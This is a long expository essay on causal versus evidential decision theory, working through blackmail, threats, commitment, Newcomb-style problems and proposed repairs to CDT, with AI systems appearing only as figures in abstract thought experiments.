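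Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem. When she decides to swap, the agent who follows CDT holds a debt of $100, while the one who follows EDT holds an empty box. Paying $60 to get rid of the debt is the best the CDT agent can still do. He concedes that it seems odd for her to pay for the swap whichever box she took, given that she had no reason to prefer any of the three when she chose.

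## Why does a causal decision maker give in to threats?

Just as the seller with two boxes made money by predicting what an agent who follows CDT would buy, a blackmailer can make money by predicting what she would pay to avoid. A threat here is a conditional promise to harm somebody, made to change what that person does, even though carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. Others have little reason to threaten an agent who is known to refuse. But once somebody has made a credible threat, CDT tells her to pay whenever paying is better for her than suffering the harm.

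### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both himself and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once he starts the program, it stops only if the agent wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He doesn't want to incriminate himself, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay, and he is a perfect predictor. If he starts it, she gets a letter explaining all this.

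The case has three steps:

1. The blackmailer predicts whether the agent would pay.
2. He starts the program or leaves her alone.
3. If he has started it, she pays or refuses.

| | Agent | Blackmailer |
|---|---|---|
| He leaves her alone | $0 | $0 |
| He starts the program and she pays | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| He starts the program and she refuses | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

We can find the outcome by working backwards from the last step. When the agent reads the letter, the program is already running, and nothing she does can change that. Under CDT she therefore compares only the last two rows, and she pays $1,000 to save $1,000,000. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so he starts the program because he will get $1,000 if he does and nothing otherwise.

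Like a CDT agent, an agent who follows EDT pays, because she takes it as given that the program is running. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both would pay beforehand for a chance to commit to refusing. An agent sure to refuse would never get the letter and would keep her $1,000.

### Why the harm has to be automatic

Suppose the blackmailer had no program and would have to publish the information himself. Publishing after a refusal would cost him $1,000,000 and gain him nothing. If he also follows CDT, he won't publish, so an agent who knows this can safely refuse. A threat is credible only if the target has reason to believe that the harm will follow a refusal.

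*An Essay on Bargaining*, by Thomas Schelling, gives the classic account of this problem. Someone who makes a threat of this kind has no incentive to carry it out, either before or after the other party acts. But he does have an incentive to bind himself to carrying it out, since "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". He might stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent who is paid to carry out the threat and bears none of the costs. Schelling uses a term from accident law to describe the result: a successful commitment leaves the other party with the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster.

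The commitment also has to hold after the target refuses. Both sides would then like to call off the harm, and if the target can see a way for the threatener to do so, she has less reason to believe him. This is why the blackmailer in the example can't stop his own program.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains that someone who makes a promise has to give something up if it succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat has to give something up only if it fails. A blackmailer who is certain of being paid therefore expects to lose nothing by threatening enormous damage to himself, so he might risk $1,000,000 to gain $1,000. The harm needn't be worse for the target than for him. Schelling's example is a driver who threatens to smash another driver's old car with his own new one, which may work if the other driver believes him.

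Slantchev calculates what a commitment can be worth in a crisis between two countries. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1, and if neither does, both get 0. In the equilibrium he considers most reasonable, each country escalates with probability 1/5 and expects −0.2. Suppose one country can first make itself unable to back down, and the other sees this. The other can then choose only between −5 and −1, so it backs down, and the committed country gets 1. A leader who follows CDT would make this commitment, because it causes the other side to back down.

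Automatic threats have risks of their own. Slantchev mentions the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will contaminate the whole atmosphere after any nuclear explosion on its territory, but hasn't told the Americans about it. A commitment can't deter an opponent who doesn't know about it. Another risk is that nobody can stop a fully automatic system if it goes off by mistake.

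### Plans that are rational at every step

Game theorists can exclude threats that nobody would carry out by requiring subgame perfection, a formal condition that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, according to the online economics library Econlib. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards. A set of strategies is subgame-perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. In *Award ceremony speech*, which presented the 1994 economics prize to Selten, John Nash and John Harsanyi, Mäler explained that some Nash equilibria depend on "empty" threats or promises, which a player would have no interest in carrying out. Selten's requirement excludes these equilibria.

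In the earlier case of the blackmailer without a program, one Nash equilibrium is that he threatens, she pays, and he would publish if she refused. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, since she would lose $1,000,000 by refusing. But in the subgame that follows a refusal, publishing is a bad choice for him, so his threat is empty and the equilibrium isn't subgame-perfect.

The game with the program has two Nash equilibria. In one, he starts the program and she pays. In the other, she would refuse, so he leaves her alone. The second is an equilibrium because she already loses nothing and he would lose $1,000,000 by starting the program. But if he did start it, refusing would be worse for her than paying. Subgame perfection therefore excludes her plan to refuse for the same reason it excludes the other blackmailer's plan to publish, and only the equilibrium in which she pays is left.

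An agent who follows CDT meets the standard because she picks the best act at each point, given what has already happened. This protects her against bluffs but not against threats that are carried out automatically. Her critics would prefer the equilibrium in which she refuses. The usual reason for excluding it is that the blackmailer could start the program and rely on her to give in when she saw the letter. That reason is good if she will decide afresh at that point, but not if she will keep to the plan that was best beforehand. The two sides disagree about whether she should keep to that plan.

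Schelling's advice to targets fits CDT. He says that stubbornness or disbelief can deter a threat, but only if the target shows it before the threatener has committed himself. Being unable to comply is even better. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and locks. Police officers could write a car's number on a ticket that couldn't be erased before they spoke to the driver, so any threat the driver made came too late. An agent who follows CDT would make such arrangements in advance, but she pays if she hasn't made them by the time the threatening letter arrives.

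### Counterfactual blackmail

The demand in mechanical blackmail is tiny compared with the harm. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the demand is two-thirds as large as the harm. An AI system has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the system at least $150 million each. Once he deploys the virus, the system can prevent the crash only by sending him $100 million within a day. He is very averse to risk and will deploy the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

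If the virus is in place, a system that follows CDT loses $100 million by paying and at least $150 million by refusing, so it pays. The researcher foresees this and deploys the virus. He would not deploy it against a system that would refuse, so such a system loses nothing. Soares and Fallenstein call the case "counterfactual blackmail".

They add that under CDT, someone building such a system should design it to refuse, because the design affects what the researcher will predict. As in Newcomb's problem, CDT favours a commitment only if it is made early enough to influence the prediction.

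### When the threatener makes mistakes

With a perfect predictor, a policy of refusing costs nothing, because the agent never has to carry it out. If the predictor is fallible, he will sometimes threaten people who refuse, and they will suffer the harm. Suppose he is right with probability *q*, whether the target would pay or refuse. He then threatens payers with probability *q* and refusers with probability 1 − *q*. Let *c* be the sum he demands and *h* the harm to the target. A policy of paying costs *q* × *c* on average, and a policy of refusing costs (1 − *q*) × *h*. Refusing is cheaper when

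$$q > \frac{h}{c+h}$$

In mechanical blackmail this threshold is 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 0.999. In counterfactual blackmail, if the harm is exactly $150 million, it is 150/250, or 0.6.

| Accuracy (*q*) | Mechanical: pay | Mechanical: refuse | Counterfactual: pay | Counterfactual: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500 | $500,000 | $50 million | $75 million |
| 0.6 | $600 | $400,000 | $60 million | $60 million |
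| 0.9 | $900 | $100,000 | $90 million | $15 million |
| 0.999 | $999 | $1,000 | $99.9 million | $150,000 |
| 0.9999 | $999.90 | $100 | $99.99 million | $15,000 |

So refusing is not always the better policy, even for someone who can reliably commit to one in advance. A blackmailer who correctly predicts nine times in ten whether his victim will pay is good at predicting people, but refusing mechanical blackmail from him costs over a hundred times as much, as a policy, as paying. Refusing is hardest to justify when the demand is small and the threatened harm is great, because the harm from one threat made by mistake outweighs the savings from many threats avoided.

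Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In their calculation, the blackmailer always threatens payers and threatens refusers by mistake with probability 0.0009. Paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs $900 on average, so functional decision theory recommends refusing, even to an agent who has already received the blackmail letter. If the probability of a mistake were above 0.001, refusing would cost more than $1,000 on average and the theory would recommend paying.

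These figures assume that the blackmailer acts on his predictions, but his mistakes hurt him too. In both cases he gains the amount *c* that a payer loses, and he suffers the same harm *h* as a refuser. If half of his possible targets would pay, he profits from threatening those he expects to pay only if *q* is above the same threshold, *h*/(*c* + *h*). A sensible blackmailer with lower accuracy would threaten nobody.

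If nearly everyone pays, however, the blackmailer can profit even if he sometimes threatens refusers by mistake. Suppose 990 out of 1,000 targets of mechanical blackmail would pay, and his predictions are right 95 per cent of the time. On average, he collects $940,500 from the payers and loses $500,000 through mistaken threats to refusers. Each refuser loses $50,000 on average, while each payer loses $950. A refuser is therefore poorly protected if most others pay, and she has no protection against someone who makes threats regardless of what he predicts.

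### Is it too late to refuse?

Causal theorists can accept all of this arithmetic and still say it is the answer to the wrong question. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines an agent who has done something that would ruin her if it became public. She can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. If she were the kind of person who refuses, she probably wouldn't have been blackmailed, but he considers that irrelevant because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

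He adds two conditions. First, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even someone who refuses could find herself in this position. Second, the agent is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't discourage future blackmailers.

The second condition is needed because CDT can recommend refusing when paying would lead to more threats. If the trading system expected that paying would bring a second demand for $100 million, and that refusing would prevent it, CDT would compare losing $200 million by paying with losing $150 million by refusing, and recommend refusing. But this depends on refusal deterring later threats. If everybody knows which threat will be the last, they expect an agent who follows CDT to pay then, whatever she did before. Refusing the threat before it therefore deters nobody, so she pays that one too, and the same reasoning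 extends back to the first. Selten found the same difficulty for a chain of shops that wants to deter competitors in one town after another.

Critics reply that the blackmailer threatened her because of how he expected her to respond. If her way of deciding led to refusal, he would probably have left her alone, so they think she is mistaken to treat the threat as fixed when deciding how to respond. Schwarz agrees that agents who are known to refuse will face fewer threats. But he counts this as a reason to be disposed to refuse, not as a reason to refuse once threatened, which is the same distinction that causal theorists draw when they defend taking both boxes.

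The two sides also measure success differently. Those who pay do far better than those who refuse among people who have received the same threat, but refusers may do better once people whom nobody threatens are included. A reader of Schwarz's post argued that the second comparison is the right one, since situations in which refusers do worse are either impossible or rarer than those in which they do better. Schwarz conceded that purely selfish agents who follow functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. He still preferred to judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, but said he couldn't prove that this test was better.

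Another reader passed on a suggestion, similar to Neal's point about simulations, that the agent might be only the hypothetical person the blackmailer considers when making his prediction. Her answer would then help decide whether he threatens the real agent. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He holds the threat fixed, while Yudkowsky and Soares let it vary with how the agent decides. Pointing to winnings doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whose winnings to compare.

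The $1 example is less decisive than it looks, though. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of refusing loses less on average only when the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million. Against anyone less accurate, someone who chooses policies in advance would also plan to pay. Refusing may seem mad partly because no real blackmailer can predict people that well. Counterfactual blackmail is a better test, since the demand is large and refusing loses less on average even when the blackmailer is only moderately accurate. Paying is much less obviously right in that case, though the causal argument for it is exactly the same.

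### Threats, offers and warnings

An agent who follows CDT responds to threats, offers and warnings in the same way, by choosing the option with the best consequences. Someone with a policy of refusing threats has to tell the three apart, or she will turn down good bargains and ignore real dangers.

Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make her better off if she does. Both definitions need a baseline to compare the result with. Robert Nozick distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning says he won't beat him tomorrow if the slave performs a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient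 prefers, here the moral one, so he counted the proposal as a threat.

Blackmail is also hard to classify morally, because the blackmailer may threaten something he is entitled to do, such as reporting a crime to the police. Kiener notes that some philosophers consider such a proposal illegitimate because it improperly links the threatened act to the demand.

For an agent choosing a policy, it is more useful to ask whether others would still harm her if they knew that she never gave in. The mechanical blackmailer would leave her alone. Nozick's slave owner would presumably go back to the daily beatings, so a policy of refusal wouldn't protect the slave, even though his proposal is a threat by Nozick's standard.

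A warning tells someone about harm that doesn't depend on the speaker's hope of changing her behaviour. Schelling observes that when a firm says it will cut its price if a competitor does, it may only be describing what would then be in its own interest. The competitor can't prevent the price cut by being known to ignore such statements, because the firm would make it anyway. Being known to ignore warnings about storms or thieves doesn't prevent those harms either. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that threats and warnings also differ morally, because a bluffed threat is likely to be both a worse wrong and a different kind of wrong than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source.

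Some demands for money come with bad news but no threat. In the XOR blackmail puzzle, an agent receives a letter demanding payment, but paying would do nothing to prevent the harm it mentions. CDT recommends refusing, while EDT recommends paying.

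## Can causal decision theory be repaired from within?

An agent who follows CDT can often foresee that she will defect against her copy or give in to a blackmailer, and that she will be worse off for it. Some philosophers think she can avoid this without giving up CDT. She might commit herself beforehand, care about more than her own payoff, or take seriously the possibility that she is a simulation someone is running to predict her choice.

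### Committing in advance

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which a commitment could save an agent's life. The agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't make her pay, but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying. Yudkowsky and Soares treat being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000. Once she reaches the city, paying gains her nothing, so under CDT she keeps the money. She knows this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

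Suppose the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't. Someone who wouldn't pay loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Someone who has bound herself to pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. CDT therefore recommends that she spend up to $979,010 on a way to bind herself before the driver questions her, because the commitment causes the driver to believe her.

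A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calculates that an agent who follows CDT or EDT expects $11,000 here, while an agent who can bind herself to take only the million-dollar box when it is full expects $990,010, again a gain of $979,010.

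CDT doesn't endorse every commitment that correlates with good outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two offers, an example they trace to earlier work by Yudkowsky and by Simon Burgess. The first, made before the prediction, would bind an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The second would bind her not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. A CDT agent accepts the first offer because it makes the million more likely. She rejects the second because the lesion causes the cancer, so giving up smoking wouldn't protect her. Sjölander shows the relevant difference in a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, which has an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision theory but none from her act.

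Commitment works for coordination too. In Hi-Lo, CDT recommends that an agent who is about to be copied bind herself to High, because both copies will then choose it. Two strangers can also reach High if one binds herself to it and the other sees her do so. A target of blackmail has to show that she is committed to refusing before the blackmailer commits himself, as Schelling advised.

However, the agent must foresee the problem and find a device that will hold her to her word. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) objects that an agent who follows CDT must incur a penalty just to limit her own options.

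Repeated play sometimes makes a commitment unnecessary. Suppose a partner will cooperate until the agent defects, and then defect in every later round. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, the agent gains 1 by defecting now and loses 1 in every later round. CDT recommends cooperating if the chance of another round is always above one half. A reputation for refusing threats can benefit an agent in the same way. But neither helps in a single encounter that nobody will hear about.

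### When the prediction is already out of reach

A commitment can only influence predictions made after it. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that follows CDT, can rewrite itself, and will soon face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. If it gets the chance before it is copied, it rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If its first chance comes after the copying, it leaves itself as it is, even though its preferences are the same, because rewriting itself would no longer affect what the copy does.

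Soares and Fallenstein also work out how such a program would change its whole way of deciding if it could. From then on, it would carry out whichever plan would have had the best effects if adopted at the moment of the change. If it makes the change on Monday, it takes one box when a predictor examines it on Tuesday, but both boxes when the predictor examined it on Sunday, even if it doesn't see the boxes until Friday.

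They then construct a case called "retro blackmail" to exploit this. The threat is the same as in counterfactual blackmail, with $100 million demanded and $150 million at stake, but the researcher now makes his prediction from a copy of the AI system's original source code. He knows that the system will get a chance to rewrite itself before he decides whether to deploy the virus, so he has to predict from the old code whether it will do so.

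If the old code would lead the system to make itself refuse, the researcher won't deploy the virus. But a system that follows CDT sees no benefit in the change, because nothing it does now can alter the old code or what he infers from it. If it expects him to deploy the virus anyway, the change would only make it lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might even pay $49 million to prevent somebody else from making the change. It would reason the same way if the chance to change itself came before the researcher obtained the code, as long as he was going to base his prediction on the original version.

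This may not matter much for people, since nobody has an exact record of how they used to reason. It matters more for a program whose original code still exists somewhere. Its designer could have avoided the problem by writing different code, but according to CDT, the program itself can't avoid it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice if, by its own standards, people should stop using it. They report that Burgess and James Joyce accept CDT's inconsistency over time as rational. Burgess and Joyce don't contradict themselves, since what an agent can cause changes over time. But this change also means that commitments don't fully repair CDT. A CDT agent who meets her copy without having prepared will still defect, and defecting will still be rational by CDT's standards.

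### Committing to everything at once

She could try to prepare for all such problems now, including those she has no particular reason to expect. Wolfgang Spohn has recommended this for Newcomb's problem. Schwarz objects in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that people disposed to take one box don't necessarily do better overall. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor fills the closed box only after predicting that the agent would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge case, which yields $1,000 for someone who would take one box in the original problem and $1,001,000 for someone who would take two.

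Yudkowsky and Soares would call this unfair, because the predictor rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. That objection doesn't answer Schwarz here, because an agent who uses CDT to choose a commitment cares about all its effects, fair or not. She therefore has to estimate which of the two problems she is more likely to meet.

A reader of Schwarz's post argued that this is easy to estimate, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, and hardly anyone rewards a disposition to betray trust. This seems right about everyday life, and it makes a general commitment to being trustworthy a good bet under CDT. But the argument doesn't extend to predictions that others have already made, and it leaves open whether a person can bind herself just by deciding to.

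### Keeping to a plan without a binding

Schwarz takes binding literally and holds that an agent who has bound herself to take one box has in effect turned her future self into an automaton. When the time comes, she carries out the plan without deciding to take one box. Schwarz can therefore hold that a rational agent may end up taking one box even though she could never rationally decide to.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded in 2004 that an ideally rational agent needs the ability to bind herself, and Schwarz has some sympathy with this. Christopher Meacham compared their conclusion to the claim that such an agent needs the ability to choose at random, which he thinks is clearly false. Either way, having the ability is different from following CDT, and an agent who lacks it can't gain it from a theory of rational choice.

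Other philosophers think a rational agent can keep to her plan without any such mechanism. Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice" in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent adopts the best plan available and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if a different act would now suit her better. She would resolve in the desert to pay the driver and then pay him in the city. If she had time to plan before the blackmailer made his prediction, she would resolve to refuse and keep to that.

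In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire will pay an agent a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, and she doesn't have to drink it to keep the money. Kavka thought a rational person couldn't form the intention, because she would know that by the afternoon she would have no reason to drink. David Gauthier thinks she can form it, and that it is then rational to drink, because drinking is part of the plan that makes her life go best. CDT, like Kavka's view, implies that she has no reason to drink in the afternoon, since drinking would then only make her ill.

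Gauthier had already proposed a similar idea for the prisoner's dilemma, which he called "constrained maximization". As Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, a constrained maximizer looks for the combination of acts that the players would have agreed on if they could have signed a binding contract. She then does her part, provided she has some assurance that the others will do theirs. A straightforward maximizer does what is best for herself given what she expects of the others.

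Gauthier argues for this by asking which disposition it would pay an individual to have. As Sugden points out, it pays to be a constrained maximizer only if players can read one another's dispositions well enough and enough of the population are constrained maximizers. For example, suppose each player independently reads the other correctly with probability *q*, and a constrained maximizer cooperates only with people she takes to be constrained maximizers too. Let *s* be their share of the population. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, a constrained maximizer expects *s* + *q*, and a straightforward maximizer expects 1 + 2*s*(1 − *q*). Constrained maximization does better when

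$$q > \frac{1+s}{1+2s}$$

If half the population are constrained maximizers, *q* has to be above 0.75 for them to do better than straightforward maximizers. If one in ten are, it has to be above about 0.92. In a population of straightforward maximizers, a constrained maximizer never does better.

A constrained maximizer cooperates with her exact copy, because knowing that the other player is a copy gives her all the assurance she needs. Gauthier didn't apply constrained maximization to Hi-Lo. He thought ordinary maximizers could solve that game with an extra principle, much like Harsanyi and Selten's axiom. Sugden replies that such a principle already tells the players what to do together, and he would apply constrained maximization to Hi-Lo as well.

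McClennen's and Gauthier's proposals are better understood as rivals to CDT than as repairs, because neither's agent follows CDT when she acts. Keeping the $1,000 once she is in the city has better consequences than paying it, and defecting against her copy has better consequences than cooperating. CDT can explain why it would be good to have become such an agent, but it still implies that her later acts are irrational. Gauthier holds that if a disposition is rational to choose, the acts that express it are rational too, but causal theorists deny this in Newcomb's problem.

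### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz would keep CDT and change the agent's preferences. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, two clones each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose one of them cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, staying silent too means a total of two years instead of ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten whatever she does. Staying silent is never worse and may be better, so she can follow CDT and cooperate.

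CDT can recommend cooperating even if she cares less about her clone than about herself. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises her clone's by 2, whatever the clone does. CDT therefore recommends cooperating if she values the clone's payoff more than half as much as her own. In Lewis's version, where she gives up $1,000 and the other prisoner gains $1,000,000, she only has to value the other's payoff more than a thousandth as much as her own.

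Schwarz suggests that pride can protect an agent from blackmail. Someone who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. In mechanical blackmail, refusing costs her $999,000 more than paying, so not submitting has to be worth more than that to her. In counterfactual blackmail, it has to be worth more than $50 million. Parfit's hitchhiker will pay the driver if keeping her word is worth more than $1,000 to her.

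Schwarz thinks evolution could have produced agents like these, and refers readers to Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* for the details. He says that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that CDT must be wrong because people cooperate and resist threats. Most people care about others, fairness and their own integrity, so their behaviour is compatible with CDT.

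However, such preferences can leave the agent worse off. An agent who cares about everybody will also cooperate with a stranger who defects, and she then gets 0 while he gets 3. A proud agent who refuses mechanical blackmail can lose far more than one who pays if the blackmailer mispredicts. A designer could make the agent proud only towards blackmailers who predict accurately. But the designer would then be working out the best policy first and choosing preferences to produce it, so the right answer would come from the designer's reasoning rather than from CDT.

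The repair also changes the question, because the critics asked what an agent should do if she wants only her own payoff. Schwarz's answer is still that she should defect and pay the blackmailer. She cannot always avoid this by acquiring better preferences, because if she follows CDT, she has a reason to become proud only while doing so can still influence the blackmailer.

Shared preferences don't solve coordination either, since the players in Hi-Lo already want the same outcome. Sugden describes two footballers who can score only if both choose left or both choose right, with a slightly better chance on the right. Their coach tells both beforehand to go right. One player objects that going right is a good move only if his teammate does the same, and that his teammate has heard no better reason from the coach than he has.

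Schwarz accepts that caring about others also doesn't change what causal decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. Nobody benefits if the agent leaves the $1,000 behind, so concern for others gives her no reason to do so. One could stipulate that she dislikes transparent boxes, but stipulating a suitable desire could make any theory recommend any act. Schwarz replies that such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours.

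### Doubting which instance one is

The remaining repair changes the agent's beliefs about who she is and keeps the decision rule and her preferences the same. Neal defended taking one box against a nearly perfect predictor on the grounds that the agent may herself be the predictor's simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine the limits of this approach in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

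Cooper and colleagues begin with a predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time. She might toss a coin, and fill the closed box at random if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and predicts whatever the simulation chooses. The agent could be in one of three situations: real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. Cooper and colleagues mostly use a rule called "thirding", which here gives each situation a probability of one third. More generally, the rule makes the probability of being in a situation proportional to the expected number of times it occurs.

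Taking one box earns the real agent $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she isn't. The expected gain is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667, so CDT recommends taking one box. This assumes that the simulation wants the real agent to get the money. A simulation that cared only about itself, and expected the predictor to switch it off at once, would have no reason to take one box.

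To state the general result, Cooper and colleagues compare two ways of evaluating a policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent performs each act. One is the policy's value before anything happens, given that every prediction and copy varies along with it. The other is causal. The agent assumes that all other instances of her follow the policy, and asks whether a different act would do better in this one place, wherever it is. CDT allows the policy if no other act would. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about where the agent is, allows a policy π exactly when

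$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \pi(a)}\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid \pi] \le 0 \quad \text{for every act } a$$

The expression on the left is the rate at which the policy's advance value changes as the agent shifts it slightly towards always doing *a*. So CDT allows a policy if and only if this rate is not positive for any action *a*. The best policy always passes this test, because no shift can raise its value.

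The two evaluations agree because a small shift in policy slightly changes what each instance does, and for very small shifts the total effect is the sum of the effects each change would have alone. Thirding weights the instances in the same proportions as this sum. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that the best policy passes when all the instances are exact copies. Cooper and colleagues extend this to looser kinds of dependence, including predictors who don't run simulations.

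### Blackmail with one simulation

Mechanical blackmail shows that a policy can pass the test without being the best one. Suppose the blackmailer runs one simulation of the agent reading his letter, and starts his program only if the simulated agent pays. If the program is running, the real agent loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. The agent doesn't know whether she is the simulation, and either way she cares only about the real agent's money.

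Suppose first that she expects always to refuse. The blackmailer then never starts the program, so no real agent reads the letter. If she is reading it, she must be the simulation. Paying would make him start the program, and the real agent would then refuse and lose $1,000,000. So she should refuse, as she expected to.

Now suppose she expects always to pay. There will be one simulation and one real reader, so she gives probability one half to being either one. If she is the simulation, refusing would save the real agent $1,000. If she is real, refusing would cost $999,000 more than paying. Paying is better by ½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000, so again she should do as she expected.

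If she pays with probability *p*, independently in each place, the advance value of her policy is −1,000,000*p* + 999,000*p*² dollars. Three policies pass the test.

| Probability of paying (*p*) | Average loss | Causal advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$1,000,000 |
| 0.5005 | $250,250 | $0 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $499,000 |

The middle policy is the worst possible policy, and it passes because the value curve is flat at its lowest point. But it is unstable, because an agent who thinks she is slightly more likely than this to pay has a reason to pay, and one who thinks she is slightly less likely has a reason to refuse. Always paying and always refusing are both stable, and an agent who has followed CDT until now probably expects to pay.

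Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in their own example, a complicated prisoner's dilemma between twins. Their method allows a player never to cooperate, to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time, or to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time. The last is the best policy, and the 36 per cent policy is the worst.

Newcomb's problem doesn't have this difficulty. With one simulation, a policy of taking one box with probability *p* is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*). This rises with *p*, so only taking one box passes the test. In the blackmail case, the simulation and the real agent face a coordination problem, because what each should do depends on what the other will do.

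The result in Hi-Lo is no better than before. If two copies each choose High with probability *p*, each expects 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)². This falls until *p* is 1/3 and then rises, so the test allows always choosing Low as well as always choosing High. Adding Arntzenius's requirement that an ideally rational agent end up in the best equilibrium would single out High, and refusal in the blackmail case, but these results would come from the requirement, not from the doubt about who is choosing.

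### Limits of the method

The result requires the predictor's behaviour to change smoothly with the agent's policy. A predictor who fills the box only if the agent is certain to take one box doesn't meet this condition, because even the smallest chance that the agent takes two leaves the box empty. Cooper and colleagues prove that when the predictor's behaviour can jump like this, CDT rules out the best policy in some problems, whatever reasonable beliefs the agent has about where she is. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of her that may exist, and none to being in a situation that never occurs.

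The method also stretches the idea of being a simulation. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor who relies on the agent's genes. No commitment the agent makes after birth can influence this prediction, so CDT would recommend taking both boxes even when she is planning ahead. Their definition of the best policy nevertheless favours taking one box, because it lets the prediction vary with the policy even without a causal link. To reach that policy by causal reasoning, the agent has to act as if she might be in the predictor's test of her genes. It is hard to see any reason for her to believe this, except that it gives the same answer as EDT.

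Twins who are separate players, whom Cooper and colleagues call Dorothea and Theodora, raise a different problem. Suppose they play the ordinary game with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1. The method fixes in advance whose payoff counts, say Dorothea's. The agent assigns probability ½ to being each twin. If she is Dorothea, cooperating costs Dorothea 1, and if she is Theodora, it gives Dorothea 2. The expected gain is ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½, so CDT recommends cooperating.

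But this agent would give up her own payoff for Dorothea's if she turned out to be Theodora. A selfish agent wants the payoff of whichever twin she is, and she gains 1 by defecting in either case. In Newcomb's problem it is natural for a simulation to care about the real agent, since only the real agent gets any money. Each twin has her own payoff, so a selfish agent who is unsure which twin she is will cooperate only if her preferences change as well.

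The agent may also have no doubt about which twin she is. If the twins wear shoes of different colours, each can look down and tell, though they may still reason alike. Cooper and colleagues point out that the method then fails unless the agent gives some probability to being the twin in the other shoes. They are willing to allow this, but a causal theorist would probably say that she should believe what she sees.

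## Does evidential decision theory do better?

A causal decision maker cooperates with her copy only if she committed herself early enough, cares about the copy's payoff, or doubts which of the two she is. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) needs none of these conditions, because she treats her own choice as evidence of what her copy will choose. This reasoning also helps her in coordination games, but not against a blackmailer. It can also lead her to give up something good just to avoid bad news.

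### Copies, coordination and threats

EDT recommends cooperating with an exact twin and choosing High with one in Hi-Lo. It also recommends stag in the stag hunt, because the agent expects 3 from hunting stag with her copy and 2 from hunting hare. Her initial expectation about the copy's choice makes no difference, because she revises it to fit whichever act she is considering.

It matters again when the other player is only somewhat like her. Suppose she thinks he will match her choice with probability *k*, and will otherwise choose Low whatever she does. High is worth 2*k* to her and Low is worth 1, so she chooses High only if *k* is above 1/2. In the stag hunt, if he would otherwise hunt the hare, she hunts the stag only if *k* is above 2/3. So two strangers who expect little of each other can still get the worse outcome.

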